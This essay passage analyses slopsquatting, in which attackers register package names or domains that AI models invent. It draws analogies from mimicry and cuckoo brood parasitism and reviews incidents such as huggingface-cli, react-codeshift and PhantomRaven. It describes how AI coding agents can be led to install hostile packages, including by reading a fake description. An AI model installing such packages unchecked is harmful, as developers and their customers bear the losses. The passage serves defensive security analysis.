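It is hard to tell whether the near misses meet the second criterion, because Churilov compared them with every registered package, popular or not. Resembling another package helps the attacker only if that package has a reputation to borrow, as one with millions of users does. A fairer test would compare the 54 names only with packages that developers know, and would check how many ordinary package names of the same length are just as close to one.

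According to *Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish*, any analysis of mimicry has to centre on the receiver's perception. White therefore measured the difference between spider and flower in a model of fly vision, rather than relying on how similar they look to people. Counting changed letters is a sensible measure for human typing errors, but an AI model closely links bs4 and beautifulsoup4, despite their very different spellings, because they appear together in so much text.

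So some of the 46 remaining names may well have an original that the letter count misses. The original could be a command, as with huggingface-cli, or a package that tutorials call by an informal name. Anyone who took over such a name would be exploiting a real project's reputation, even if the two names shared few letters.

Other kinds of invented identifier often have a more obvious original. The invented web domains that Unit 42 collected came from questions about real brands, and a fake login page at one of these domains would copy the brand's own. In the repository addresses that Spira and colleagues studied, the project is real and only the owner is wrong, so an attacker who puts a copy of the project at that address is a mimic in the ordinary sense.

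### Can a name imitate a style?

A name that doesn't copy any particular package could still be counted as mimicry, because it imitates the way packages are named. Many add-ons for Django, a Python toolkit for building websites, have names that begin with "django-". Users have learned what the prefix means, so a new name that starts with it looks familiar.

Biology offers good support for this. Artiga and Paternotte mention a caterpillar that looks like a snake but not like any one species of snake, and Australian orchids that resemble a whole group of yellow and brown pea flowers. *Convergent evolution of floral signals underlies the success of Neotropical orchids* describes orchids that offer no reward and resemble several rewarding species at once. The resemblance was often closer than chance would produce, and the researchers think this form of mimicry evolved at least 14 times in one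 group of orchids.

Nelson (2014) discusses how hard it can be to say what an aggressive mimic is imitating. If mimicry always required one identifiable original, many accepted cases would no longer count.

Botanists have a separate category for the vaguest cases. *Evolution and development of three highly specialized floral structures of bee-pollinated Phalaenopsis* lists seven ways in which orchids deceive pollinators, including Batesian floral mimicry and generalised food deception, in which a flower has the general look and scent of flowers that offer food. A package name that merely sounds right is closer to generalised food deception than to Batesian mimicry.

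The reply is too broad. Honest developers also follow naming conventions, so nearly every new package would count as imitating the style of the others. Style also doesn't explain why an AI model gives one plausible name hundreds of times and never gives thousands of equally plausible ones.

Resemblance does not explain the attacker's choice very well either. In the orchids, the resemblance persists because it attracts pollinators. An attacker who wants to exploit AI errors registers a name because AI models keep giving it, and would have the same reason to register a string of random letters if the models kept giving that. The name sounds right because the AI model built it from familiar parts, and the attacker only takes it over. So if two attackers registered the same near-miss name, one because it resembled a popular package and the other because it appeared in an AI model's answers, only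 the first would be a mimic on Artiga and Paternotte's definition.

A name's style could still matter later, when a developer reads the answer before running the command. The developer might stop at a string of random letters but accept a name that contains a familiar prefix or a well-known company's name. An experiment could test this by showing developers invented names with and without such features and counting how many of each they try to install.

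### Who is deceived?

In ordinary mimicry, the mimic is present before the receiver makes its mistake. For example, a *Photinus* male cannot fly to a false flash until a *Photuris* female produces one. In slopsquatting, the AI model usually makes its mistake first, by giving an invented name that the attacker then registers.

The attacker has not deceived the AI model unless the model looks the name up. Otherwise, the model receives no signal from the package and would have given the same name if the package had never existed. Sensory exploitation is also not a good description of this case, since a frog has to hear the chucks. The attacker is more like a spider that builds its web across a path insects already use.

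The developer wrongly believes that the name recommended by the AI model belongs to an established package that matches the model's description. This deception is unusual because the attacker's package has the recommended name, so the developer has not confused two names.

Artiga and Paternotte's account can cover this, since they argue that a lie can copy something that has never existed. A liar's sentence can deceive even if nobody has spoken it before, because an honest speaker would have said it if it were true. In the same way, the attacker's package stands in for the legitimate package that the developer expects to find under that name.

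This makes slopsquatting a form of mimicry, but if the original can be a package that has never existed, looking for originals no longer helps to predict which names are at risk. A defender who expects ordinary typosquatting can watch for new packages whose names are close to popular ones. That would catch some of the 54 near misses but overlook most of the other names an outsider could register. To find those, the defender has to query the AI models, as the attacker does.

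The answer changes again when an AI agent looks up a package before installing it. The agent may find the attacker's package, read its description and take it for genuine. The AI model is then a receiver too, which gives the attacker a reason to make the package look genuine.

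## Brood parasitism and the decision to accept or reject

Anyone who checks a package before installing it can mistakenly trust a hostile one or reject a good one. A bird that finds an odd egg in its nest can make the same two kinds of mistake. Biologists have measured how much each mistake harms the bird, and their results help show when a defence is worth having.

### How cuckoos exploit parental rules

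A brood parasite gets another animal to raise its young. About 1 percent of bird species breed only in this way. The habit evolved seven separate times in birds, according to Feeney, Welbergen and Langmore (2014) in *Advances in the Study of Coevolution Between Avian Brood Parasites*.

*Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts* (Davies, 1999) describes how the common cuckoo parasitises a nest. The female visits in the late afternoon, while the host is still adding to its clutch. She removes one egg, lays her own in its place and leaves, in less than ten seconds. Her egg needs one day less incubation than the host's eggs, so it hatches first. The chick, a few hours old and still blind, then pushes everything else out of the nest. Its foster parents feed it for about 20 days in the nest and another two weeks after it leaves, even as it grows to six times their own weight.

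The parents follow rules that normally work well, such as feeding whatever begs in the nest. The cuckoo chick exploits this rule mainly through sound. Davies reports an experiment in which reed warblers fed a single blackbird or song thrush chick less than a cuckoo chick of the same weight. When researchers played cuckoo begging calls from a loudspeaker beside the blackbird or thrush chick, the warblers fed it as much as they would a cuckoo. The calls of a whole brood of reed warblers had the same effect. The cuckoo's very rapid call seems to make up for the parents seeing only one open mouth.

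### The reed warbler experiments

Hosts can defend themselves earlier, by throwing out a foreign egg or deserting the nest. Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke tested this on reed warblers at Wicken Fen, a wetland in Cambridgeshire, in 1985 and 1986, and published the results in 1988. They made resin eggs with the size and weight of real cuckoo eggs and painted them to look either like the warblers' own eggs or clearly different. They put one into each nest during the laying period. They counted a rejection if the model egg disappeared or the birds deserted the clutch, and an acceptance if the birds were still incubating the model six days after completing the clutch. At some nests, they also let the warblers see a stuffed cuckoo before adding the egg.

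In *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, Thorogood and Davies (2013) report how many model eggs the warblers rejected in the original experiment and when researchers repeated it in 1997 and 2012.

| Model egg | 1985–86 | 1997 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlike the warblers' own | 31 of 42 (74%) | 32 of 126 (25%) | 11 of 59 (19%) |
| Like the warblers' own | 1 of 25 (4%) | 6 of 39 (15%) | 3 of 26 (12%) |
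| Like their own, after they saw a cuckoo | 9 of 23 (39%) | 5 of 30 (17%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |

In the 1980s, the warblers rejected most of the odd eggs and kept nearly all the lookalikes. When they had just seen a stuffed cuckoo, they rejected 39 percent of the lookalikes, or 56 percent according to Davies. The lookalike eggs were the same in both cases, so the warblers' decision depended on more than the egg's appearance.

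Further tests explained the cuckoo's laying routine. The warblers threw out even lookalike eggs that appeared before they had started laying. They were also more likely to reject an egg that appeared at dawn, when they lay their own, than one that appeared in the afternoon, when they are often away. A cuckoo that lays a matching egg very quickly, in the afternoon and during the hosts' laying period, avoids all of these triggers. Removing a host egg made no difference to the warblers' response, so the cuckoo must do this for some other reason.

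By the time of the later experiments, cuckoos had become rare at Wicken Fen. They laid in 24 percent of reed warbler nests in 1985 but in only 1 percent in 2012. The warblers' defences declined too. In the 1980s, 96 percent of pairs mobbed a stuffed or wooden cuckoo at the nest, but by 2012 fewer than half did. They still mobbed jays and sparrowhawks about as often as before, so they had not become less aggressive in general. Thorogood and Davies think individual birds were adjusting to the local risk, because egg rejection fell faster over the first 12 years than a genetic model allows.

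### Better eggs, then better chicks

Comparisons between species suggest that cuckoos and hosts have adapted to each other. Birds that cuckoos cannot use, because they nest in holes or feed their chicks on seeds, rarely reject eggs that look unlike their own. Rejection therefore probably evolved in response to cuckoos. Most European hosts reject such eggs, and the cuckoos that specialise in these hosts lay reasonably good copies of their eggs. The dunnock, a small garden bird with plain blue eggs, rejects none, and the cuckoos that use its nests lay pale brown, spotted eggs.

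From this evidence, Davies infers a sequence that begins with hosts that accept any egg and cuckoos whose eggs don't match any host's. Once cuckoos are common enough, hosts that reject odd eggs leave more young, which favours cuckoos with matching eggs. When the match is very good, hosts may do better to accept again. The cuckoos may instead switch to a new host, which starts the sequence over. Some hosts have also evolved egg signatures, patterns that differ from one female to the next.

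For a long time, biologists doubted that any host rejected cuckoo chicks. In 1993, Arnon Lotem offered an explanation for why hosts would accept them. Many birds learn what their own eggs look like from their first clutch. If that clutch contains a cuckoo egg, the bird learns to accept that kind of egg too, but it still recognises its own. Accepting every chick is safer than learning to recognise chicks in the same way. If a cuckoo emptied the bird's first nest, the only chick left to learn from would be the cuckoo, and the bird would reject its own young for the rest of its life.

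Some hosts get around this problem by abandoning cuckoo chicks. In *Escalation of a coevolutionary arms race through host rejection* (2003), Langmore, Hunt and Kilner reported on superb fairy-wrens, small Australian birds that are the usual hosts of Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo. This cuckoo easily gets past their egg defences. The fairy-wrens never deserted their own broods, but they abandoned 40 percent of nests that contained a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick and every nest that contained a lone chick of the shining bronze-cuckoo, which uses fairy-wrens only occasionally.

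Feeney and colleagues explain that the main cue is the number of chicks. A cuckoo chick that has pushed the others out is always alone, so a parent can respond to a lone chick without learning what its own chicks look like. The cuckoo can hardly hide this cue, since it is alone because it pushed the others out.

But the rule sometimes goes wrong, because a fairy-wren brood can also shrink to one chick. In *Flexible cuckoo chick-rejection rules in the superb fairy-wren*, Langmore, Cockburn and colleagues combined 20 years of observations with experiments in which they swapped chicks between nests or made broods smaller. Fairy-wrens sometimes abandoned a single chick of their own. Experienced females made this mistake less often and were better at abandoning cuckoos. The birds were also more likely to abandon lone chicks when cuckoos were more common.

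The difference between 40 and 100 percent suggests that the specialist has adapted. *The coevolutionary arms race between Horsfield's Bronze-Cuckoos and Superb Fairy-wrens* (2010) concludes that the cuckoo's chicks came to resemble fairy-wren chicks because the hosts were rejecting them.

Hosts can reject cuckoo chicks with few errors. *Visual discrimination of polymorphic nestlings in a cuckoo-host system* studied fan-tailed gerygones, small songbirds, in New Caledonia. The parents threw out all 15 shining bronze-cuckoo chicks that hatched in their nests, each within a day of hatching, and the researchers never saw a parent throw out its own chick.

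### Why hosts keep foreign eggs

It is harder to explain why so many hosts accept eggs that look nothing like their own. Davies considers two possibilities. One is evolutionary lag, meaning that rejection would benefit the host but has not evolved yet. The necessary trait may never have arisen, or selection may be slow because cuckoos parasitize few nests. The other is equilibrium, meaning that the host is already better off accepting, because rejection does more harm than good.

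The best evidence for lag comes from the brown-headed cowbird, a North American brood parasite that has spread widely over the past two hundred years as people cleared forests. Davies describes a study in which Hosoi and Rothstein compared the cowbird's old hosts, which live in grassland and scrub, with forest birds that have met it only recently. The old hosts reject more, and among them, the species that lose the most young to cowbirds reject the most. The new hosts show no such pattern. This is what one would expect if only the old hosts have had time to adapt.

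In *Constraints on egg discrimination and cuckoo–host co-evolution*, Lotem, Nakamura and Zahavi (1995) found support for the equilibrium explanation among great reed warblers in central Japan. The birds rejected only 61.5 percent of cuckoo eggs, but 94 percent rejected eggs that looked very different from their own, so nearly all of them could reject eggs. Under the lag explanation, the population might instead have been a mixture of birds that could reject eggs and birds that could not.

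Acceptance was most common in the middle of the season, when more of the breeding females are young. Young females lay more variable clutches, so one that throws out the odd-looking egg may well be throwing out her own. Lotem and colleagues therefore see acceptance as a compromise between the harm of raising a cuckoo and the harm of mistakenly rejecting one's own eggs. They think this explanation applies best where cuckoo eggs closely resemble the host's and cuckoos are uncommon.

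Rejection often does hosts little harm when the eggs are easy to tell apart. *Host responses to interspecific brood parasitism* reports that birds damaged or rejected their own eggs in 5.6 percent of 323 blackbird nests and 4.1 percent of 121 song thrush nests. These figures may be too high, because possible errors also occurred in 2.9 percent of blackbird nests and 6.9 percent of song thrush nests in the control groups.

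Some parasites make rejection more harmful to the host. *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems* (Ruiz-Raya and Soler, 2020) describes how great spotted cuckoos destroy the clutches of magpies that have rejected their eggs, after which the magpies accept more cuckoo eggs. Davies points out that this could hardly work for a cuckoo whose chick kills the whole brood, since the host would gain nothing by accepting the egg.

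Lag and equilibrium are often hard to tell apart. In the experiments that Davies compiled, 27 of 51 cowbird hosts rejected less than a quarter of odd eggs, compared with 15 of 58 cuckoo hosts. Lag could explain this, because many cowbird hosts became hosts only recently. But a mathematical model by Fugo Takasu gives a similar result at equilibrium. As some hosts begin to reject, the number of cowbirds falls, and the remaining hosts may then meet too few cowbirds for rejection to benefit them. Davies expects both lag and equilibrium to occur in nature.

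### The acceptance threshold

Whether a host should reject eggs depends partly on how common cuckoos are. Davies gives the example of a reed warbler that normally has four eggs. If it accepts every egg, it keeps all four when no cuckoo has visited and loses them all when one has.

A warbler that tries to reject lookalike eggs picks the wrong egg 30 percent of the time. If there is a cuckoo egg in the nest, a warbler that makes this mistake loses its whole brood. In the other 70 percent of cases, it removes the cuckoo egg but breaks half an egg of its own on average, so it keeps 2.5 of the three that the cuckoo left. Overall, it keeps an average of 0.7 × 2.5 = 1.75 eggs. If there is no cuckoo egg, Davies assumes that the warbler still makes a mistake 30 percent of the time and loses 1.2 eggs when it does, so it keeps about 3.6 on average.

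| Average number of the host's own eggs left | No cuckoo egg | Cuckoo egg |
|---|---|---|
| Host accepts | 4 | 0 |
| Host tries to reject | 3.6 | 1.75 |

Rejection gains 1.75 eggs if there is a cuckoo egg and loses 0.4 if there is not. If q is the share of nests with a cuckoo egg, it pays to reject when

q × 1.75 > (1 − q) × 0.4

which means when q is above about 19 percent. (With 3.64 eggs instead of the rounded 3.6, the answer would be 17 percent.) In the original analysis, Davies et al. (1996), in *Recognition errors and probability of parasitism*, put the threshold somewhere between 19 and 41 percent. The British average is 6 percent, so reed warblers usually do better to keep a lookalike egg. A cuckoo at the nest raises the chance that one of the eggs is foreign, and rejection may then pay.

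The same reasoning applies to any item that might be foreign:

p × A > (1 − p) × B

The host should reject an item when pA > (1 − p)B, which is the same as p > B / (A + B), where p is the chance that the item is foreign, A is the loss the host avoids by rejecting a foreign item, and B is the loss from rejecting one of its own.

The biologist Kern Reeve developed this idea in 1989 into models of the acceptance threshold, which is how suspicious an item must look before the host rejects it. The more an egg differs from the host's own, the higher p is. If cuckoos become more common, p rises for every egg, and the host should reject eggs that it would previously have kept. If rejecting its own eggs by mistake becomes more harmful, the host should accept stranger eggs. When foreign eggs and the host's own overlap in appearance, any threshold will lead the host to accept some foreign eggs, reject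 some of its own, or both.

*The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 361 papers that cite Reeve's work. Only 45 of them derived a prediction from the models. Of those, about 80 percent found what they predicted, 11 percent found partial agreement and 9 percent found disagreement. This is good support, although Reeve co-wrote the review, and most of the papers that cite the models are about insects recognising their nestmates.

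Recent experiments also show that the rejection threshold can shift. In *Cuckoo Hosts Fine‐Tune Their Egg Rejection After Experiencing a Parasitism Event*, grey bushchats mostly kept blue model eggs that resembled their own only slightly. After researchers put a very different kind of egg in their nests, most of the birds rejected the blue ones.

However, the birds do not always reject the eggs that look most different from their own. Ruiz-Raya and Soler report that some thrushes reject brownish eggs more readily than bluish ones, even when both differ equally from their own. Such a bird can have a sensible threshold for rejecting one kind of foreign egg and still accept another kind.

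### A package check with mostly false alarms

Suppose an AI model recommends 1,000 packages, of which 10 are hostile. An automatic check stops 90 percent of the hostile packages and, by mistake, 5 percent of the good ones. It stops 9 hostile packages and about 50 of the 990 good ones, so roughly 85 percent of the packages it stops are good.

The check is still useful, because it reduces the share of hostile packages from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 940 among those that pass. Most of the alarms are false because there are 99 good packages for every hostile one. The check's results would be very different if hostile packages were more or less common.

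| Hostile packages per 1,000 | Hostile packages stopped | Good packages stopped | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | 49.5 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 50 | 98% |

These numbers are illustrative. The real share of hostile packages is probably well below 1 percent, because an invented name leads to one only if an attacker has registered it.

A developer can use Reeve's rule to decide what to do when the alarm goes off. With 10 hostile packages per 1,000, there are 5.5 false alarms for every true one. Rejecting the package is therefore better if installing a hostile one would do more than 5.5 times as much harm as giving up a good one. Stolen passwords usually do far more harm than spending a few minutes finding another package, so the developer should take the alarm seriously even though it is probably false.

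Developers may still learn to ignore the check. They see its alarms one at a time, and most are false. If 85 percent are false, nearly one developer in five will find that their first ten alarms were all false. Each false alarm takes time to deal with, whereas ignoring a true one may have no visible result, because malicious code can run without anyone noticing. The alarms therefore come to seem like a nuisance. Once developers click past them out of habit, the check no longer protects them, however accurate it is.

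Noticing a problem and acting on it are separate steps for birds too. *Relationships between egg-recognition and egg-ejection in a grasp-ejector species* reports that birds touched the experimental egg but left it in place in nearly 18 percent of the nests where they touched the eggs. The paper describes this as recognition without rejection and proposes that motivation determines whether a bird that recognizes the egg ejects it.

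The closest parallel to ignored alarms comes from Wicken Fen. In 1985 and 1986, seeing a cuckoo made the warblers much more likely to reject a lookalike egg, but by 1997 the sight had no detectable effect. Thorogood and Davies suggest that more of the birds by then had never learned that cuckoos were a threat. The later samples were small, with only 14 nests in 2012, so a weak effect could have gone unnoticed.

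Unlike the warblers, which sensibly relaxed after cuckoos had become rare, developers may relax because of false alarms while attacks are becoming more common.

A second source of evidence can reduce false alarms. According to the University of Cambridge, reed warblers eject suspect eggs only when signals from their neighbours support what they see locally. Suppose a second check, as accurate as the first, examines the roughly 59 packages the first one stopped, and that their errors are independent. About 8 hostile packages and 2.5 good ones would fail both checks. Only 23 percent of the alarms would then be false, but nearly 2 of the 10 hostile packages would get through instead of 1. If both checks relied on the same clue, the improvement would be smaller.

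### Who is the host?

A reed warbler decides whether to keep an egg and loses its brood if it decides wrongly. In software, one party makes the decision and another bears the loss if it is wrong.

| | Cuckoo and reed warbler | Attacker and software user |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The warbler | The AI model, sometimes with a developer's approval |
| Who bears the loss? | The warbler | The developer, the employer and their customers |
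| Where is the parasite? | In the warbler's nest | On the registry |
| Who can improve the defence? | Selection acts on the warbler | Mainly the AI provider, the registry and the makers of coding tools |

The developer or company is still the host, since it suffers the loss. The registry provides the nest and distributes the attacker's package, but does not suffer the same loss. If an agent installs packages without asking, the user may have no part in the decision to accept one.

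This split between choosing and paying weakens the incentive to improve the defence. If each hostile package costs users $10,000 and each good package stopped by mistake costs them $50, the check in the case above saves them 9 × $10,000 = $90,000 and costs them 49.5 × $50 = $2,475, so they should want it.

The AI provider's costs would be different. Suppose each hostile installation costs it only $100 in lost business, because few victims trace the attack to the AI model. Suppose each false alarm costs it $20, because annoyed customers move to a competitor. The check would then save the provider $900 and cost it $990. A provider that cared only about its own income would leave the check out, even though its customers would be $87,525 better off with it. These amounts are made up, but the same problem arises whenever the provider bears a much smaller share of the losses from attacks than of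 the losses from false alarms.

Registries face a similar problem. A registry may block too little, because the author of a legitimate package will complain if it is blocked, while most of the loss from a hostile package falls on the people who install it. A registry that was heavily blamed for every attack might block too much, since much of the resulting harm would fall on honest authors.

Providers and registries still have an incentive to improve the defence, because providers want companies to trust their coding tools and registries also depend on trust. PyPI already bars many invented names. Providers and registries also have an advantage that no warbler has, because a single change can protect very many users. Improving the defence could therefore take them much less effort than it would take each developer to do so separately, even though the developers have more to gain.

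One party can defend others well if it has a reason to care about their losses. In a honeybee colony, the guards at the entrance decide which bees to let in, but the whole colony suffers if robbers take its honey. Scharf and colleagues cite a study in which honeybees let in more bees, both nestmates and strangers, when nectar was plentiful and robbery therefore did less harm. Guards respond to the colony's losses because they belong to it and share its genes. Contracts or liability rules could give an AI provider a similar reason to care about its users' losses by making it pay for some of them.

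Developers who install packages without checking them may be like the cowbird's new hosts, since slopsquatting is recent and they may not have adapted yet. Or they may be like the reed warblers, since an individual developer may be better off skipping the check if hostile packages are rare and checking every package by hand takes a long time. One could distinguish these explanations by seeing whether developers check more once attacks become common. Neither explanation applies if an AI provider leaves out a useful check because other people bear the losses.

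The bird comparison works best for a company that runs its own agents, decides which packages they may install and pays for any damage. Such a company can set its acceptance threshold based on its own losses, much as a reed warbler does. A hobbyist who pastes a command from a chatbot also bears the loss, but has little influence over how the AI model chooses packages or which ones the registry accepts.

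## Do attackers and AI models adapt to each other?

Cuckoos and their hosts have adapted to each other. Hosts threw out eggs that looked unlike their own, so cuckoos evolved eggs that match, and repeated parasitism led hosts to evolve to reject odd eggs. There is not yet evidence for most of a similar cycle in slopsquatting, in which attackers register the names that AI models invent, developers correct the models, and attackers look for new errors.

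### What coevolution requires

In 1980 the ecologist Daniel Janzen complained that biologists were using the word "coevolution" for almost any close relationship between species. He reserved it for cases in which one population evolves in response to a trait of a second, and the second then evolves in response to that change.

Two species can fit together well without any such history. In one of Janzen's examples, a mammal eats a fruit and spreads its seeds. The mammal may have arrived in the area with its tastes already formed and eaten whatever fruits suited it.

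Richard Dawkins and John Krebs explained in 1979 that coevolution becomes an arms race when the responses escalate. If foxes get faster, only the faster rabbits escape, and later foxes have to be faster still. They also pointed out that such races are often lopsided. A rabbit that loses the chase dies, but the fox only misses a meal, so selection acts more strongly on the rabbits.

For attackers and AI models, the claim breaks down into four premises:

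1. Attackers look for the errors that AI models make.
2. They register names because AI models invent them.
3. AI developers change their models or tools because attackers do this.
4. Attackers then change their methods because of what the developers did.

The first three together would meet Janzen's definition of coevolution, if deliberate changes count as evolution. All four would be the beginnings of an arms race.

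### Researchers who registered invented names

Researchers provide the clearest cases of someone registering a package name because an AI model invented it. Lanyado's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an early test that asked GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, 457 questions. The model recommended at least one nonexistent package for almost 30 percent of them. A larger test later turned up the invented name huggingface-cli, and Lanyado published a harmless package under it.

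Willison reports that the package was downloaded 30,000 times in three months, while *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* reports more than 15,000 downloads between December 2023 and March 2024 and adds that nobody knows how many of them came from AI-written code. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, the command had also been copied into the installation instructions for GraphTranslator, a project from the Chinese company Alibaba. A developer who followed those instructions would have installed the package without asking an AI model anything.

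A second well-known case was found without querying an AI model. *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes how Eriksen collected commands from published packages and GitHub, then checked whether the packages they named existed. One of the missing packages was react-codeshift, whose name blends those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name appeared in 237 repositories, all of which traced back to a single change on October 17, 2025, when somebody added 47 AI-written skills to a project. About 100 of the repositories were direct copies of that project, and one user had put the file containing the name into more than 30 others.

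Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered the name on January 14, 2026. The empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because automated scanners fetch every new package. Such downloads usually stop right away, but this package kept getting one to four a day. Eriksen believes these came from AI agents following the skills. That is plausible, but the published counts cover only the first few days and do not identify the downloaders.

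An AI model may have invented the package name react-codeshift only once, and people then spread it by copying. The case therefore shows how far one error can spread, but it is poor evidence that models keep making the same error. Some retellings miss this distinction. In *幽靈依賴*, 張 (2026) says that AI agents wrote the name repeatedly and that all 237 repositories downloaded the package automatically.

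Headlines can also make a demonstration sound like an attack. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs, 2026) reports on researchers who used invented names to run code through popular AI assistants. Their work shows that such an attack is possible but is not evidence that one has happened.

### Did the malicious names come from AI output?

Amazon has given one of the more direct warnings, saying that attackers "are beginning to probe AI-based code systems" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*). Probing might mean collecting invented names or testing how a coding assistant reacts to hostile code. Two large campaigns on npm provide more detail.

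In October 2025 Koi Security, a software security company, reported 126 npm packages that collected information from the computers that installed them. The packages had been downloaded more than 86,000 times in total. Koi Security called the campaign PhantomRaven and wrote that the publisher had picked package names that AI models invent, and that some victims had installed the packages on an AI model's advice. But it did not report querying any AI model or explain how it knew that victims had followed such advice.

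The three examples in the report are all real package names with the first part missing. They are add-ons for ESLint, which checks JavaScript code for mistakes, and Babel, which converts it to run in older browsers. Both tools let programmers leave out that first part in settings files. A programmer who copies the short form from a settings file into an install command will ask npm for the wrong package. An AI model trained on many such files could easily do the same, so these names could come from human error as well as AI error.

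Other researchers explained the package names differently. Sonatype's *PhantomRaven* (2025) added 83 packages to the list and described the names as imitations of company brands such as Adobe and Airbnb, without mentioning AI errors. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, traced another 88 packages, which the same publisher released between November 2025 and February 2026. They call this slopsquatting, but they use the word for any plausible name that no real project has claimed. They say one group of names catches developers who forget to type an organisation's prefix. Another group copied the names of a company's private packages, which looks more like dependency confusion.

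PhantomRaven may not have been an attack. In March 2026 the publisher contacted Misal and Raj of the security company Endor Labs and denied any malicious intent. The publisher said the data was meant to prove to companies that they were vulnerable. Companies often pay researchers for such proof. Endor Labs softened its wording. It also found no sign that the packages had sent out passwords or other secrets, whereas Koi Security had described them as stealing credentials. Still, the packages collected far more data than such proof requires, nothing in them mentioned research, and the publisher had used more than 50 throwaway accounts.

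The second campaign was plainly hostile. In early August 2026, somebody published hundreds of npm packages in about 48 hours. The packages installed software that gives an outsider control of the user's computer. Socket's *Flooding Dropper* counts 789 different packages and 865 published files.

OpenSourceMalware, a service that tracks malicious packages, published the first report, *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*. Despite the confident title, OpenSourceMalware writes in the report that the names appear to be either AI errors or random combinations. The title of Loupia (2026), *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, presents the AI explanation as a fact.

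Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* describes a simpler method. Many of the package names combined a few recurring terms, such as "bnpl" ("buy now, pay later"), with other words, and the publisher seemed to have automated the naming. Sonatype does not mention AI errors.

Some of Churilov's figures allow a rough check of whether the attacker behind the August campaign worked from common AI errors. In April 2026, the five AI models in that study invented 536 npm names. By November, somebody had registered three of them, one with malware, so at most three of the campaign's 789 names could have been among the 536. The check would miss a package that npm had deleted without leaving a record, and the study's questions may not have covered the payment tools that the August names refer to. But the overlap should have been larger if the attacker had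 relied on such errors.

The attacker did not need to know those errors, because where names are free, many guesses can replace a good prediction. If each of the 789 names had only a 0.5 percent chance of catching a victim, the chance that at least one would catch a victim is 1 − 0.995^789, or about 98 percent.

To show that names came from AI output, a researcher would need the attacker's own records, or a test showing that the AI models available at the time gave the attacker's names more often than similar names that nobody registered. The reports on PhantomRaven and the August campaign contain neither. According to 張, hackers linked to North Korea have also tried to steer AI models towards malicious packages by publishing material about those packages.

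### Domains registered after AI models produced them

The evidence about timing is better for web addresses. Unit 42 collected roughly 250,000 domains for 913 brands and watched for anyone registering them. It reports that attackers registered some of them 18 to 51 days after its two AI models first gave the name. It does not describe the 18-day case individually.

| Organisation that the site imitated | When somebody registered the domain | What the site did |
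|---|---|---|
| A postal service's online marketplace | 23 days after the AI models gave it | Collected payment and identity details |
| A national postal service | 51 days after | Offered a malicious Android app |
| A betting company | 45 days after | Collected passwords |
| A competing betting company | 40 days after | Targeted the same region in the same way |
| A regional European bank | 35 days after | Not described |
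| A large bank in the United Arab Emirates | 11 months before | Collected passwords |

These cases include only three separate decisions to register a new domain after the AI models had produced it. One person or group registered both betting domains within 18 minutes. The European bank's domain had been registered before, so somebody had already thought of it.

Unit 42 gives most attention to the postal marketplace. Both AI models produced the domain on March 8, 2026, and an attacker registered it on March 31. Files on the attacker's server showed that an AI coding assistant had helped copy real shop pages and write the software behind the fake ones. Unit 42 concludes that the attacker, like its own researchers, got the domain from an AI model's prediction. But the records it describes show only that the assistant helped build the site, not that it suggested the domain.

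Alternatively, attackers and AI models may arrive at the same names independently. Criminals were adding words like "login", "app" and "business" to brand names long before chatbots existed, and an AI model trained on many real web addresses will combine the same parts. Unit 42's list also averages about 274 domains per brand, so an attacker who thinks up a few plausible addresses for one of these brands has a fair chance of matching a domain on the list.

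Coincidence could easily produce this many cases. Suppose that criminals, without consulting any AI model, register one in every 10,000 such domains over two months. A list of 250,000 would then yield 25 apparent predictions. Unit 42 does not report how many domains on its list were registered in total, or how often people registered similar domains that the AI models had not produced. Without those two numbers, the dates cannot show that attackers follow AI errors. Unit 42 also has a reason to stress the threat, because its parent company sells protection against such domains.

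The case of the bank in the United Arab Emirates supports the rival explanation. An attacker registered the domain on April 1, 2025, 11 months before the AI models in the study produced it. The models probably did not learn it from their training text. Unit 42 argues that they cannot have learned any of the malicious domains that way, because both models came out before anyone registered those domains. That reasoning fails for this domain, since one of the models came out in June 2025, but training text usually ends months before a release. Unit 42 describes the case as one in which people and AI models "independently converged" on a name. The attacker might have asked an older AI model for the name, but could have guessed it without one.

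A fake login page is just as dangerous to the people who land on it however the attacker chose its address. In Unit 42's test, AI models gave 2.1 million addresses, of which threat databases already listed 13,229 as malicious. The attacker's method matters more for predicting what will happen after a developer corrects the models. Attackers who copy AI errors will look for new ones, while those who guess will keep registering the same kinds of names, which fewer users of AI tools will reach.

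### What became of 2,282 invented names

The best evidence on whether registrations follow AI errors comes from Churilov, who tracked a full set of invented package names instead of picking out striking cases. By November 7, 2026, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names from the April test, or 1.1 percent. The share was 1.3 percent on PyPI and 0.6 percent on npm.

Only one of the 25 packages is known to have contained malware, and npm has removed it. Two others had no code, and the publisher of one described it as a name reservation. Churilov did not inspect the files in the other 22, so they could belong to attackers, researchers, or developers who liked the name.

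Even those 25 registrations may have had nothing to do with AI. A developer who wants a short, descriptive name may well choose one that an AI model has also made up. Nobody has measured how often people register equally plausible names that no model invents, so we cannot tell whether 1.1 percent is high.

Among the names that had stayed unpublished, the median registration came 89 days after April 30, close to the 95 or so expected if registrations had been spread evenly over the 191-day period. The lack of an early rush is weak evidence that attackers were not collecting the same errors and racing to register them.

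An accident also let Churilov test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. On April 29, 2026, PyPI's security team and Socket received a private list of the names that all five AI models had invented. The next day, the list was published by mistake in the study's public repository and an open archive. Churilov noticed in July but did not fully remove it from the repository's history until November 7. People had downloaded the archived copy 20 times, and a stranger's public copy still exists.

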